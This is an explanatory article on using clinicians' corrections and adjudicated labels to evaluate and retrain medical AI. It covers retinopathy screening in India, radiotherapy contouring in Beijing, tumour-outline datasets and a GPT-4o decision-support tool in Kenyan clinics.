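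Some disagreements were about definitions. Diabetes can also cause macular oedema, a swelling at the centre of the retina, and graders infer it from fatty deposits nearby. Some specialists counted deposits within two disc diameters of the centre (the disc is where the optic nerve enters the eye), but the protocol's limit was one. A majority vote would only have shown which definition more specialists used. The specialists noticed the difference when they talked, and regraded the affected images.

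### When three graders are better than one

Suppose three graders answer a yes/no question and each is right 80% of the time. If their errors are independent, all three are right with probability 0.8³ = 0.512, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.384. The majority is therefore right 89.6% of the time.

Shared errors reduce this benefit. Suppose all three graders misread dust spots on 10% of the images, and their errors on the rest are independent. If each grader is still right 80% of the time overall, the majority is now right only 86.9% of the time. Adding more graders could not raise that above 90%, because they would all misread the dust too.

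The ophthalmologists' results suggest that shared errors were a problem. Each of the three wrongly graded 0.9% to 2.5% of the images without moderate disease as moderate or worse. If those mistakes had been independent, two of the three would have made the same mistake on only one or two of the roughly 1,600 images, but their majority vote produced 31 false alarms. Dust may explain some of these, since Krause and colleagues found the same artefacts in many images. The ophthalmologists' misses, however, were close to independent. Their majority vote caught 83.8% of the diseased images, and independent errors would have given about 85%.

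During adjudication, the three retina specialists discussed only the images on which they disagreed, so if all three made the same mistake, it went straight into the reference standard. Their consensus is also limited to what a photograph can show, so it misses disease outside the frame.

### What 3,737 settled labels were for

Google's developers trained the model on about 1.67 million photographs with ordinary grades, most of which came from the screening network that supplied the images. Retina specialists settled the grades of another 3,737 images, equal to 0.22% of the training set. The developers used these for tuning, choosing the image resolution, network design and other settings that gave the best results on the settled grades. The specialists' grades didn't directly adjust the model's parameters.

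The team then tested the model on the 1,813 separate images, using both kinds of reference standard. These are the AUCs for detecting moderate or worse retinopathy:

| Version | Judged by majority vote | Judged by consensus |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier model | 0.952 | 0.942 |
| Earlier model with sharper images | 0.978 | 0.960 |
| Full new model | 0.986 | 0.986 |

The new model was clearly better, but it is hard to say how much the settled labels contributed, because it also had sharper images, more training data and a newer network design. The team didn't tune a version on majority votes for comparison, so these other changes might have worked nearly as well without the specialists' discussions.

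There is better evidence that the consensus labels made improvements easier to see. When the task was to detect even mild disease, sharper images raised the AUC from 0.952 to 0.984 measured against the consensus, but by only about 0.01 measured against the majority vote. A likely reason is that sharper images let the model detect microaneurysms that the graders overlooked, which count as false alarms under the majority vote. A microaneurysm fills at most one pixel in the old images and about seven in the new ones. For moderate disease, however, the gain from sharper images was slightly larger under the majority vote (0.026) than under the consensus (0.018).

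When a developer has little money for experts, a few thousand carefully settled labels may be more useful for choosing between versions of a model than for adding to a training set of more than a million. The labels have to match the definition used in the clinic, though. For macular oedema, the tuning labels followed the two-disc definition and the test labels the one-disc definition, which may account for some of the model's 97 false alarms for that condition.

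### Monitoring in India

Google's system, now called ARDA, has screened more than 600,000 people in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu. It has European approval but is not among the three systems that Retinal Physician's *AI Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy* lists as cleared by the FDA. In *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India*, Brant, Singh and colleagues (2025) checked its results for 4,537 patients from 45 sites, using one photograph per patient taken between January 2019 and July 2023. They trace the system to a training set of about 130,000 images, so it is unclear how much of the later work by Krause and colleagues went into it.

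The team drew a random sample about once a quarter, which avoids the selection problem in Montreal's volunteered ratings. Three ophthalmologists, from a pool of 20 in the United States, graded each photograph and resolved disagreements by adjudication. For severe or proliferative retinopathy, ARDA had a sensitivity of 97.0% and a specificity of 96.4%. It graded four of these patients as only moderate, but the programme would still have referred them to an eye doctor, as it does anyone with moderate disease. For the broader category of sight-threatening disease, which includes macular oedema, ARDA failed to refer 3.7% of patients.

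These results are good, with some qualifications. The programme missed none of the 146 patients in the sample with severe or proliferative disease, but that is compatible with a true miss rate of up to 2%. Brant and colleagues estimate that the programme has referred at least 22,200 such patients, so a 2% miss rate would mean about 450 people sent home. They also excluded every photograph on which the three graders couldn't reach a consensus. Those were probably among the hardest to grade, and a clinic would still have to assess them.

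ARDA also rejected 20.9% of the photographs as too poor to grade, while the ophthalmologists rejected 13.1%. Among people over 60, ARDA rejected almost a third. The programme refers patients with rejected photographs too, which protects them from missed disease but sends some on an unnecessary trip.

Brant and colleagues describe monitoring the model but don't report using any of its errors to update it. They had suitable data, since three experts had agreed on labels for random cases from the clinics where the model works. They may have left the model alone out of caution, as they warn that an update meant to improve a model can make it worse. Their comparison with earlier research includes a trial of two models in India. The second model was better at grading retinopathy, but its false alarm rate for macular oedema was higher than the first model's, at 15.0% versus 9.3% in one group of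 patients and 11.9% versus 7.5% in another.

The quarterly samples are also too small to catch a modest decline quickly. Each had about 400 images, of which perhaps 13 would show severe or proliferative disease. If the model began to miss one such case in ten, a given sample would still have about a one in four chance of containing no misses.

### Who is wrong in a disagreement?

Suppose a model answers a yes/no question correctly 95% of the time, a human reviewer is right 90% of the time, and their errors are independent. In 1,000 cases:

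- both are right in 855
- only the model is right in 95 (1,000 × 0.95 × 0.10)
- only the reviewer is right in 45 (1,000 × 0.05 × 0.90)
- both are wrong in 5

The reviewer and the model disagree in 140 cases, and the reviewer is wrong in 95 of those, or about 68%. If a developer treats the reviewer's 140 overrides as corrections and retrains on them, about two-thirds of the new labels will be wrong.

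In general, if the model's accuracy is a and the reviewer's is b, the share of disagreements that are the reviewer's mistakes is:

a(1 − b) / [a(1 − b) + b(1 − a)]

The reviewer's skill stays at 90% in the following table, but the value of an override falls as the model gets better:

| Model's accuracy | Cases in which they disagree | Disagreements that are the reviewer's mistake |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 26% | 31% |
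| 90% | 18% | 50% |
| 95% | 14% | 68% |
| 99% | 10.8% | 92% |

Retraining on overrides may therefore improve an early version of a model but harm a later one, even if the reviewers haven't changed. The developer can't rely on a falling number of overrides to detect this, because most of those that remain may be wrong.

Shared errors increase the share of disagreements in which the reviewer is wrong. When the reviewer and the model make the same mistake on a yes/no question, they agree, so the case never appears among the disagreements. If both were wrong in 30 of the 1,000 cases instead of 5, the reviewer alone would be wrong in 70 and the model alone in 20, so the reviewer would be wrong in 78% of disagreements. With these accuracies, that share can't fall below two-thirds, however the errors overlap.

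The calculation assumes that the reviewer answers without seeing the model's output. A clinician who has seen it may override only when she is confident, which would make her overrides more reliable. She may also know things about the patient that the model doesn't. But automation bias will prevent some overrides that would have been right. In actual disagreements, the radiologists were more often right in Moscow, and the AI was more often right in Singapore.

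The direction of an override also matters. The model that Krause and colleagues tested had a deliberately sensitive threshold. It missed only 6 of the 210 images with moderate or worse disease, but it falsely flagged 123 of the other 1,603. One of the retina specialists, grading alone, had a sensitivity of 74.6% and a specificity of 99.1%. If their errors were independent among diseased images and among the rest, they would have disagreed like this:

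| Disagreement | Expected images | Specialist right |
|---|---|---|
| Model flags the image, specialist clears it | 174 | 70% |
| Specialist flags the image, model clears it | 18 | 25% |

A specialist who dismisses a flag from this model is usually right, as expected of a screening tool set to over-refer. But about 52 of the 174 dismissed images would show real disease, so a developer who retrained on every dismissal would teach the model to ignore a quarter of the diseased images in the set. These figures probably overstate the specialist's accuracy, because she also helped decide the consensus.

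A developer could instead send only the disagreements to a third reader. In the example with 1,000 cases, that means 140 readings. If the third reader chose correctly in 90% of them, 19 labels would be wrong (14 disputed ones and the 5 that nobody questioned), compared with 100 if the developer had used the original reviewer's answers. However, disputed images are harder than average, and a third reader who is right on less than 68% of them will produce worse labels than keeping the model's answers would.

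### When the model is far ahead

In some diagnostic tests, the gap between model and doctor is already much wider than in this example. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) accompanied a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, a system that works through a simulated case by asking questions, ordering tests and revising its diagnosis. According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026), the system found the expected diagnosis in 83% of 304 difficult cases from *The New England Journal of Medicine*. Physicians scored 36% with textbooks and online references, and 22% without. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and the physicians 47%.

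If the AI's and physicians' errors on the difficult cases were independent, the AI would be right in about 90% of the cases where only one of them was. Retraining such a system on these physicians' overrides would almost certainly make it worse. The gap varies widely between studies. Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026) describes a test in which an OpenAI model gave a correct or nearly correct diagnosis in 67% of emergency cases and physicians did so in 55%. By the same calculation, the AI would be right in 62% of the cases where only one of them was. With open-ended diagnoses, unlike yes/no questions, both can also be wrong in different ways, so the model isn't necessarily right when the doctor is wrong.

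These results are weak evidence about who would be right in a dispute over an eye photograph. The journal's cases are difficult and have known answers, whereas most people at a screening clinic are healthy. In the Indian sample, 82.7% of the patients with gradable photographs had no retinopathy, so the model's main risk was false alarms, which cases about sick patients barely test. Simulated patients also answer every question and never supply a blurred photograph. The doctors in the study were general physicians, according to Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026), and they worked alone, while a clinic can refer a difficult case to a retina specialist. Microsoft plans a hospital study in Boston that will compare the system's assessments of real patients with those of their physicians.

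### Better answers for disputed cases

The best remedy is evidence that depends on neither the model nor the reviewer, as a biopsy can for a suspicious lump. For macular oedema, that evidence is optical coherence tomography, a scan that shows the layers of the retina in cross-section and reveals swelling directly. Brant and colleagues acknowledge that it is better than looking for fatty deposits in a photograph, but screening clinics don't have it. The hospitals that receive referred patients could scan them and send the results to the developer. But unless the hospitals also scanned some patients whom the model had cleared, the developer would learn about the model's false alarms and almost nothing about its misses.

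Follow-up can help when there is no decisive test. If a patient returns a year later with obvious retinopathy, the grader who saw early signs may have been right. But the disease could also have developed in the meantime, so the interval should be short compared with the time the disease takes to develop.

When people have to decide the answer, a second reader shouldn't see the earlier verdicts. Otherwise the reader may defer to them, and the developer may mistake that for independent agreement. The same risk arises when a doctor corrects a model's draft, such as the outline of a tumour, because the doctor may defer to the model. An expert panel can also review cases where clinicians overrode the model, as one did in a primary care project in Kenya. Ideally, the panel wouldn't know which answer came from the model.

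As in an audit, the second reader should also get some images on which everyone agreed, though finding shared errors takes many such images. In the example above, the model and the reviewer agreed on 860 cases and were both wrong in 5 of them. A random sample of 100 of those 860 cases would more likely than not include none of the 5 errors.

Some images will remain ambiguous whatever anyone does, and a label can record that. Instead of 1 for disease and 0 for no disease, the developer can use the share of experts who saw disease, such as 0.67 for two out of three. During training, a common penalty for an output p when the label is q is:

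−[q ln p + (1 − q) ln(1 − p)]

This penalty is smallest when p equals q, so the model learns to predict a probability of about 0.67 for images that split experts two to one. If the label were the majority vote, the model would minimize the penalty on those images by predicting a probability of 1.

Vote shares can mislead if the graders haven't discussed the images first. In the 25 diseased images that the specialists' majority vote missed, at most one of the three had originally seen moderate disease, so a label based on vote share would have been 0.33 or lower. After discussion, all three agreed that the disease was there. Their first votes reflected an oversight, and training on a label of 0.33 would have made the model's output uncertain for disease that experts can recognise once someone points it out. It makes more sense to record the uncertainty that remains after adjudication.

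Developers can also keep labels from different sources apart. Krause and colleagues trained their model to predict the screening network's grades and the ophthalmologists' grades separately. A hospital could do the same with clinicians' overrides and adjudicated labels. The model could then learn from many overrides without treating them as the truth, and the developer could evaluate each new version against the adjudicated labels alone.

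## Corrected organ and tumour outlines as training data

Corrected outlines become training data more directly than any other kind of correction. An outline on a CT scan labels every voxel as inside or outside an organ, whereas a retinopathy grade is a single label for a whole photograph. When a specialist corrects a model's outline, the developer can add the corrected version to the next training set.

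Radiotherapy departments correct model-drawn outlines every day. Before treatment, an oncologist outlines the clinical target volume, which is the tumour plus nearby tissue likely to contain cancer cells, and the healthy organs that the beams should avoid. The oncologist has to fix a bad outline for the patient's sake, so the developer gets the correction without asking for extra work. However, because the oncologist starts from the model's draft, the corrected outline may keep some of the model's mistakes.

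### A rectal cancer system and its update

*Real‐world clinical impact of implementing and updating a deep learning‐based automatic contouring* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examines an automatic contouring system at a cancer hospital in Beijing. The hospital installed the first version in May 2018 and replaced it in December 2024. The team studied 50 patients from before the system was installed, 50 from when the first version was in use and 50 from after the update. For each patient, they calculated the Dice score between the model's unedited draft and the final outline that senior oncologists approved for treatment.

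| Patients treated | Model's draft | Final outline | Dice score, target | Dice score, healthy organs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before May 2018 | First version, run later for the study | Drawn by hand | 0.87 | 0.80 |
| May 2018 to November 2024 | First version | Edited from the draft | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| After the update | Second version | Edited from the draft | 0.93 | 0.95 |

After the update, the oncologists changed the drafts less. Ratings from a separate group of 21 patients are better evidence that the drafts had improved. Two senior oncologists rated unedited drafts from both versions on a five-point scale, without knowing which version had produced each one. The second version's drafts averaged 4.02 and the first version's 3.26. The second version's draft scored at least 4, meaning that it needed only minor edits, in 20 of the 21 patients, compared with six for the first.

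Six other oncologists outlined the same 21 patients. A different pair used each method, so nobody saw the same patient twice. Drawing everything by hand took 41.2 minutes on average. Starting from a draft took 21.7 minutes with the first version and 17.0 with the second, including the time the software needed. Most of the time saved came from having a draft, and the update saved about five minutes more.

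The team counted a draft as a failure if its Dice score fell outside a three-standard-deviation limit. The average failure rate dropped from 3.30% to 0.64%. One patient in 50 would be 2%, so these rates probably count something smaller than patients, perhaps single slices. Retraining on more corrected outlines of similar cases would probably reduce some of the failures. For example, the model confused the small intestine with the colon, and it performed poorly on frail patients who lay on their backs for the scan because they couldn't lie face down.

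Other failures came from missing information. The model mistook a pelvic floor muscle for cancerous lymph nodes. An MRI scan could have ruled this out, but the model only receives CT scans. If oncologists use the MRI scan to correct the outline, the new label depends on information the model doesn't receive, and training on many such labels would teach it to guess.

Wang and colleagues don't say whether the oncologists' edits helped to train the second version. Both versions were trained on the hospital's own data, and by December 2024 the hospital had more than six years of edited outlines, so the training data may well have included some of them. But the team describes the failures it found as feedback for future upgrades. The update also replaced the network design so, as in Moscow, the effect of clinicians' corrections can't be separated from that of the new design.

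### Choosing which outlines to repair

In radiotherapy, someone checks every patient's outline. Researchers who build a large dataset don't have enough expert time for that, so they have to choose which cases experts label. In active learning, software ranks the unlabelled cases by how much the model would probably learn from them, an expert labels the top-ranked ones, and the developer retrains the model and repeats the process. Luo, Yousefirizi and colleagues (2025), in *Physician-in-the-Loop Active Learning in Radiology Artificial Intelligence Workflows*, cite studies in which labelling about 5% to 50% of a dataset gave roughly the same accuracy as labelling all of it. They knew of few or no commercial radiology products designed to use active learning.

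The simplest ranking is by uncertainty. If the model gives a voxel the probability p of belonging to the liver, a common measure of its uncertainty is the entropy:

H = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

If p is the predicted probability that a voxel belongs to the organ, the entropy is 0.69 when p is 0.5 and 0.06 when p is 0.99. Averaging the entropy over an organ gives a score for the scan, and the radiologist starts with the highest-scoring scans.

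*How Well Do Supervised 3D Models Transfer to Medical Imaging Tasks?* (Li, Yuille and Zhou, 2025) describes AbdomenAtlas 1.1, a dataset of 9,262 CT scans from 88 hospitals with outlines of 25 anatomical structures. The team ranked scans by uncertainty, consistency of the predicted outlines, and overlap between the outlines of different organs. Six junior radiologists revised the AI's outlines under the supervision of four senior ones, and the model trained on the revisions. The team repeated this until the outlines needed no major changes. The senior radiologists then checked all the outlines for remaining errors.

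The dataset has more than 251,000 outlines, so ten radiologists can have redrawn only a small share of them. Most must be outlines that a radiologist reviewed but did not change. The rule for stopping also depended on the radiologists noticing errors.

Ranking by uncertainty won't find mistakes the model makes confidently. If the training labels all stop halfway up an artery, the model will predict with high confidence that the artery ends there. Comparing the labels with the model's output doesn't solve this either. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) found that such comparisons underestimate severe bias once a model has learned the bad labels. Finding these errors takes information that didn't come from the model.

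### Merlin Plus: checking outlines against written reports

One such source is the report that a radiologist wrote when the patient had the scan. Bassi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Merlin Plus*, used reports to choose which tumour outlines to correct. They started with 25,494 CT scans and reports from Stanford's hospital. In five months, four radiologists produced 1,153 outlines of tumours in nine organs, including the spleen, stomach and prostate, for which public datasets had few outlines or none. The process has six steps:

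1. A language model extracts the number, size and location of the tumours from each report. The team then trains an outlining model, R-Super, to draw tumours that fit those details. This step needs no outlines.
2. R-Super processes the scans and gives each voxel a probability of being tumour.
3. Software adjusts the result to fit the report. It erases anything more than 2 cm outside the reported organ, then moves a ball of the reported diameter through the scan to find where the probabilities inside it add up to the most. If the volume that R-Super marked there is within 30% of the reported volume, the software keeps the voxels with a probability of at least 0.5. Otherwise it takes the most probable voxels until the volumes match.
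4. The software calculates the Dice score between R-Super's original probabilities and the adjusted outline. A low score means that the model and the report conflict.
5. Radiologists correct the outlines with the lowest scores, for example the lowest 50 for each type of tumour. They have the report in front of them.
6. The team retrains R-Super on all the reports and all the outlines corrected so far, then returns to step 2.

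Suppose a report describes a tumour 3 cm across in the spleen. A sphere of that diameter has a volume of about 14 cm³, so the adjusted outline will have roughly that volume wherever the software puts it. If R-Super gave each voxel inside the outline a probability of 0.9 and all others 0, the score in step 4 is 2 × 0.9/(0.9 + 1), or 0.95, and a radiologist may never need to correct the case. If R-Super missed the tumour and gave the voxels inside the outline only 0.05, the score is about 0.10. The software still outlines a tumour in the spleen because the report describes one, but the case goes near the front of the queue.

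The team repeated steps 2 to 6 three times, with about 450 corrected outlines each time. To measure the time saved, one radiologist outlined the tumours in 20 random scans both by hand and by correcting a draft, alternating which came first. Scans with only small tumours (up to 2 cm) took 3 minutes with a draft and 16 by hand, and scans with larger tumours took 18 minutes with a draft and 52 by hand. At those speeds, 1,153 outlines would take 58 to 346 hours with drafts and 307 to 999 hours by hand, depending on the mix of tumour sizes. Bassi and colleagues don't report whether the corrected drafts were as accurate as the outlines drawn by hand.

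Accuracy is hard to judge for these tumours. When two radiologists outlined the same ones, their outlines had an average Dice score of only 0.53. When experts disagree this much, a plausible draft could easily sway the person correcting it.

A model trained on the outlines detected tumours in held-out Stanford scans with 75% sensitivity and 78% specificity. A similar model, trained only on whether each report mentioned a tumour, reached 58% and 66%. The draft outlines are unlikely to have inflated these figures, because the team used the written reports to decide which organs had tumours. But reports rarely describe a tumour's exact shape, so an outline can match the reported organ and size and still be in the wrong part of the organ.

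### How a draft's mistakes get into new labels

In *Clinical validation of AI‐assisted contouring in prostate radiation therapy treatment planning*, Arjmandi, Sebzari and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of starting from a draft. Two oncologists outlined the prostate by hand, then corrected a commercial product's drafts for the same patients two months later. A panel of three experts agreed on the reference outlines.

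| Method | Dice score between the two oncologists | First oncologist against the panel | Second oncologist against the panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drawn by hand | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| Edited from a draft | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.80 |

When the oncologists worked from drafts, they agreed more with each other but less with the panel. The unedited drafts scored 0.74, and editing closed only about two-thirds of the gap between them and the outlines each oncologist drew by hand. For the bladder, which has clearer edges on CT, the edited outlines were slightly more accurate than the hand-drawn ones. The study was small, with two oncologists, one product and 25 patients in the comparison with the panel.

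Automation bias is one explanation. Arjmandi and colleagues also suggest that the oncologists may have knowingly accepted drafts that were good enough. That is plausible, because when the team made a new treatment plan from each set of outlines, every plan met the hospital's criteria. The reason matters for judging the oncologists, but a training label contains the same error either way. Even when a correction isn't worth five minutes for one patient's treatment, it may be worth making for training, because the label will influence thousands of later drafts.

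Not every study has found a problem. In *Clinical validation of an automatic atlas‐based segmentation tool for male pelvis CT*, oncologists made 96 blinded comparisons of edited and hand-drawn outlines and rejected 7 of the edited ones and 11 of the hand-drawn ones, a difference that could easily be chance. But they judged whether each outline was acceptable, and an acceptable outline can still contain a small error that recurs in every patient.

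Clinicians may also edit less as they get used to a system. *Auditing the clinical usage of deep-learning based organ-at-risk auto-segmentation in radiotherapy* found that editing declined over about the first two months, and staff then left about 40% of outlines unchanged. Users said they had standardised their practice and now made only edits that might matter clinically. Developers therefore can't assume that an expert would have drawn the unchanged outlines the same way.

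Whether retraining removes an error can depend on how often editors fix it. Suppose a model always leaves out the top 2 cm of an organ, and editors restore it in 40% of scans. With the training penalty described for disputed eye photographs, the model learns to give each voxel a probability equal to the share of labels that include it, which is 0.40 for the missing region. If the cut-off is 0.50, the next version will leave out the region again, and if editors keep restoring it at the same rate, the error could survive any number of updates. If they restored it in 60% of scans, the next version would include it. This example assumes that the model can't distinguish the corrected scans from the others.

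Random errors in training labels do less damage than consistent ones because they differ from image to image. *Label noise in segmentation networks* (2021) tested this by removing, on average, half of each tumour's area from the training labels. Removing the left side every time reduced accuracy the most. Removing random rectangles of widely varying size didn't reduce it at all, since the labels on other images still included the missing parts. Hand-drawn outlines vary a lot from person to person. Edited ones vary less but may share the draft's errors, so they can look cleaner and still be worse for training.

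An edit may also reflect a clinician's own habits. Brouwer, Boukerroui and colleagues (2020), in *Assessment of manual adjustment performed in clinical practice following deep learning contouring*, analysed a year of edits to outlines for 103 head and neck cancer patients in Groningen, the Netherlands. They mapped the edits onto a typical shape for each organ and suspected a systematic error where staff nearly always moved the outline the same way. One such place, on the jawbone, led them to a software fault, since fixed, that deleted small separate pieces of the outline.

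Some of the largest edits, up to 80 mm, were to the lower end of the spinal cord outline. Under the guideline, the outline normally ended in the upper chest, or lower for some tumours, but staff had sometimes outlined the cord for the whole length of the scan. Retraining on all these edits would have taught the model to depart from the guideline. The team recommended more staff training as well as improvements to the model.

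### What repairing the aorta labels did

The Beijing update changed the network and possibly its training data, whereas a test on an earlier release of AbdomenAtlas changed only the labels. The test was part of a competition, described in *Touchstone Benchmark* (Bassi, Li and colleagues, 2024), in which 14 teams trained models on the release's 5,195 scans. Feedback from the teams and an automatic check of organ shapes suggested that 2.6% of the kidney labels and 32.4% of the aorta labels were faulty. Most of the faulty aorta labels were missing part of the aorta.

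Most of the aorta errors came from older public datasets that AbdomenAtlas combined without revising their labels. Some of those datasets outlined the whole aorta and others left out its upper part. The errors show what happens when a developer trains on plausible labels that nobody has redrawn, so they are poor evidence of how often radiologists defer to an AI draft.

Radiologists, helped by AI and the automatic check, reduced the faulty labels to 5.4% for the aorta and 0.6% for the kidneys. The organisers then trained the same network design on the repaired labels and compared the Dice scores:

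| Test scans | Structure | Original labels | Repaired labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Johns Hopkins, 5,160 scans | Aorta | 0.814 | 0.880 |
| Johns Hopkins, 5,160 scans | Right kidney | 0.926 | 0.927 |
| TotalSegmentator, 743 scans | Aorta | 0.738 | 0.842 |
| TotalSegmentator, 743 scans | Right kidney | 0.889 | 0.899 |

The large gains were in the aorta, where most of the repairs were made, so the new labels explain them much better than luck in training does. The kidney results suggest that a model can tolerate a few per cent of bad labels. A developer with limited expert time would probably gain more from finding the structure with the most faulty labels than from refining every label.

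Radiologists had drawn the Johns Hopkins outlines by hand, to a single standard. If these test labels had also stopped short of the upper aorta, the repaired model would have lost marks for correctly outlining the missing part.

Hand-drawn labels also contain errors. In *Label Critic*, Bassi, Wu and colleagues (2024) checked the Johns Hopkins labels with a general-purpose AI model that picks the better of two outlines of the same organ. It helped them find 188 human errors, amounting to only about 2.6% of the scans. Of these, 133 were in the aorta, because the annotators' working area had excluded the arch at its top. On AbdomenAtlas, the method's accuracy was about 94% when comparing two outlines and 72% when judging one alone.

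### Why a high score against an edited draft can mislead

Suppose a tumour fills 1,000 voxels, and a model's draft covers 800 of them and nothing else. The draft's true Dice score is 1,600/1,800, or 0.89. An editor adds 50 of the missing 200 voxels and approves the outline. Measured against this edited outline, the draft scores 1,600/1,650, or 0.97. If the editor had changed nothing, the draft would have scored 1. A score against the edited outline is a reasonable measure of how much editing a draft received, but a high score can mean either that the draft was accurate or that the editor was careless.

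The Beijing study is a rare test of this because it compared the first version of its model with both hand-drawn and edited outlines. For healthy organs, the model scored 0.80 against hand-drawn outlines and 0.88 against edited ones. Because the model was the same and the patients were similar, Wang and colleagues conclude that the drafts had guided the oncologists. For the target, the two scores were almost the same.

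Some of the extra 0.08 reflects ordinary variation between oncologists rather than hidden error. In the 21-patient experiment, two oncologists who outlined healthy organs by hand had an average Dice score of only 0.83 with each other, so even an excellent model would score below 1 against one person's hand-drawn outline. When the oncologist starts from the model's draft, much of that variation disappears, but the oncologist also misses some corrections that should have been made.

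The second version's scores of 0.93 and 0.95 have no such check, because the team compared it only with outlines edited from the model's own drafts. The team could test it on the 50 patients treated before May 2018, if those patients weren't in its training set. In the 21-patient experiment, oncologists who used its drafts scored slightly higher for the target than those who worked by hand (0.94 against 0.91). But the reference was the outline the hospital had used for treatment, and the team doesn't say when the hospital treated these patients. If it was after May 2018, the reference outlines may also have started as the model's drafts.

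A better model can score worse if the reference labels are flawed. *SIAM* (2026) describes a brain-scan model that got a lower Dice score because it drew some boundaries better, in its developers' judgement, than the reference labels did. Flawed labels can also distort tests of people using AI. In *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (2026), AI help raised 51 participants' diagnostic accuracy from 60.4% to 65.3% when the team used a dataset's original labels. When the team used an independent radiologist standard and excluded ambiguous cases, accuracy was 78.4% without AI and 80.8% with it, a difference that was no longer statistically significant.

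To find out how much its labels depend on the drafts, a hospital can pick some cases at random and have two specialists outline each one by hand, without seeing the draft or each other's work. The agreement between the specialists shows roughly how high the model can be expected to score. If the model agrees with each specialist about as well as they agree with each other, a higher score against edited outlines is little cause for concern. If the model agrees with them much less, and the edited outlines differ from the hand-drawn ones in the same places as the drafts do, the labels probably contain the model's mistakes.

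The test doesn't need many patients. If Dice scores have a standard deviation of 0.05, comparing 22 hand-drawn cases with 22 edited ones gives a standard error of about 0.015, so a gap of 0.03 would be two standard errors. At the Beijing oncologists' speed, two specialists would need about 30 hours between them to draw 22 cases each. The hospital should keep these cases out of the training set so it can also test the next version on them. For structures where the test finds a problem, specialists could also draw some of the new training cases by hand.

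## Primary care in Kenya: correcting a language model through prompts and alert thresholds

Penda Health, a social enterprise with 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, has corrected its clinical AI tool, AI Consult, many times without retraining the language model behind it. The tool sends a patient's notes, without the patient's name, to OpenAI's GPT-4o and shows the model's advice to the clinician. When clinicians found fault with the tool, Penda rewrote the prompt, changed when the software called the model, or changed which problems set off an alert.

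Most of Penda's patients see a clinical officer, who has three years of training and a year's internship but is not a doctor. Clinical officers treat conditions ranging from coughs to heart disease, often without a specialist to consult.

### The first version

Penda launched AI Consult in February 2024. A clinician clicked a button during a visit, chose a type of feedback and got a written answer. Early users complained that the multi-paragraph answers were too long for a busy clinic, so Penda added a prompt that limited answers to one paragraph. Obong'o, Njenga and colleagues (2026), in *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns*, counted 75,519 uses over eight months. The prompt for one-paragraph answers accounted for 61% of uses, and the prompt for full-length answers accounted for 15%.

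Gaps in the model's local knowledge were harder to fix by editing the prompt. Clinicians told the researchers that the model recommended drugs unavailable in Kenya and mistook a local cough syrup for an antibiotic. Penda could add a line to the prompt for each mistake, but its technology team had already found that overly detailed instructions made the answers less flexible and less accurate.

Clinicians could also give each answer a thumbs up or thumbs down. They rated 31% of answers, and 99.5% of those ratings were positive, so they gave only about 120 thumbs down in eight months.

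### Zero harmful answers, or 115

Penda's own quality team audited 100 random cases soon after the first version launched and found no harmful advice. For *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), a panel of Kenyan doctors examined 1,469 consultations that used the same version between July and September 2024. The panel found potentially harmful advice in 115 of them (7.8%), and in 67 of those cases some or all of it reached the clinician's final notes.

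| | Penda's audit | Review by the panel |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 100 chosen at random, one of which had too little documentation to judge | 1,469 chosen at random within age groups, all using the full-length prompt |
| Reviewers | Penda's quality team | Doctors recruited through a job advert |
| Record of harm | One score for the whole answer, from 1 (actively harmful) to 5 (outstanding) | A separate question about harmful advice |
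| Result | 64 scored 5, 21 scored 4, 14 scored 3 | 37 major and 78 minor safety concerns |

The audit's small size alone can't explain the gap. If 7.8% of answers were harmful, the chance of finding none in 99 would be about one in 3,000. If only the major concerns counted as harm (2.5% of answers), it would be about one in 12. The results are therefore compatible if the audit team wouldn't have counted the minor concerns as harm.

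The scoring makes that plausible. The audit's lowest score covered harms such as unnecessary tests and unsuitable treatments, but each answer got only one score, so a reviewer could give a 3 or 4 to a useful answer that included one doubtful drug. The panel had to report such a drug separately. The panel also counted omissions as harm, and about a third of the harmful answers had left out an important possible diagnosis.

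The audit team worked for the organisation that had built the tool, so it may have been lenient. The panel wasn't fully independent either, because Penda recruited its members, and two of the four people who set the reference answers for their training worked for Penda. Most records had only one reviewer, and one person reported 10 of the 37 major concerns. A later check found that many of the 37 were judgement calls. In most, the model had failed to flag a problem, such as an inappropriate treatment already in the notes, rather than recommending anything dangerous itself.

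The true rate of harmful advice probably lies between the two results. The rate may have been lower for the short prompt that most clinicians preferred, since a one-paragraph answer has less room for mistakes.

Agweyu and colleagues were concerned that clinicians adopted 58% of the harmful advice but only 22% of the helpful advice. Part of this difference may come from how the reviewers counted. A clinician who leaves a wrong drug in the notes appears to have adopted harmful advice if the model's advice supported the drug, and to have ignored helpful advice if it was against the drug. Automation bias may also explain some of the difference, but a general reluctance to change the notes would produce the same pattern. In 362 consultations, clinicians kept a risky plan despite good advice from the model. Penda's follow-up found no patient harmed by the model's advice.

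The thumbs-down button would have been a poor way to find these problems. If 7.8% of the 11,400 full-length answers from the first eight months contained harmful advice, that would be about 890 answers, more than seven times the number of thumbs down across all prompts.

### When to call the model

Clinicians used the first version in fewer than half of visits even after eight months, partly because they didn't ask for help when they felt confident. In January 2025, Penda introduced a second version that checks every visit in the background. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes how Penda prompts the model to return a colour, a reason and a suggested action. Green means no concern, and yellow is an optional warning. Red opens a pop-up that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing, but she can still reject its advice.

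Penda first considered calling the model when the clinician sent the patient to the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had usually explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to take back. Calling the model while the clinician was still writing a sentence would be too early. Penda eventually chose to call it when the clinician leaves one of five fields in the record: the main complaint, the clinical notes, the tests, the diagnosis or the medicines.

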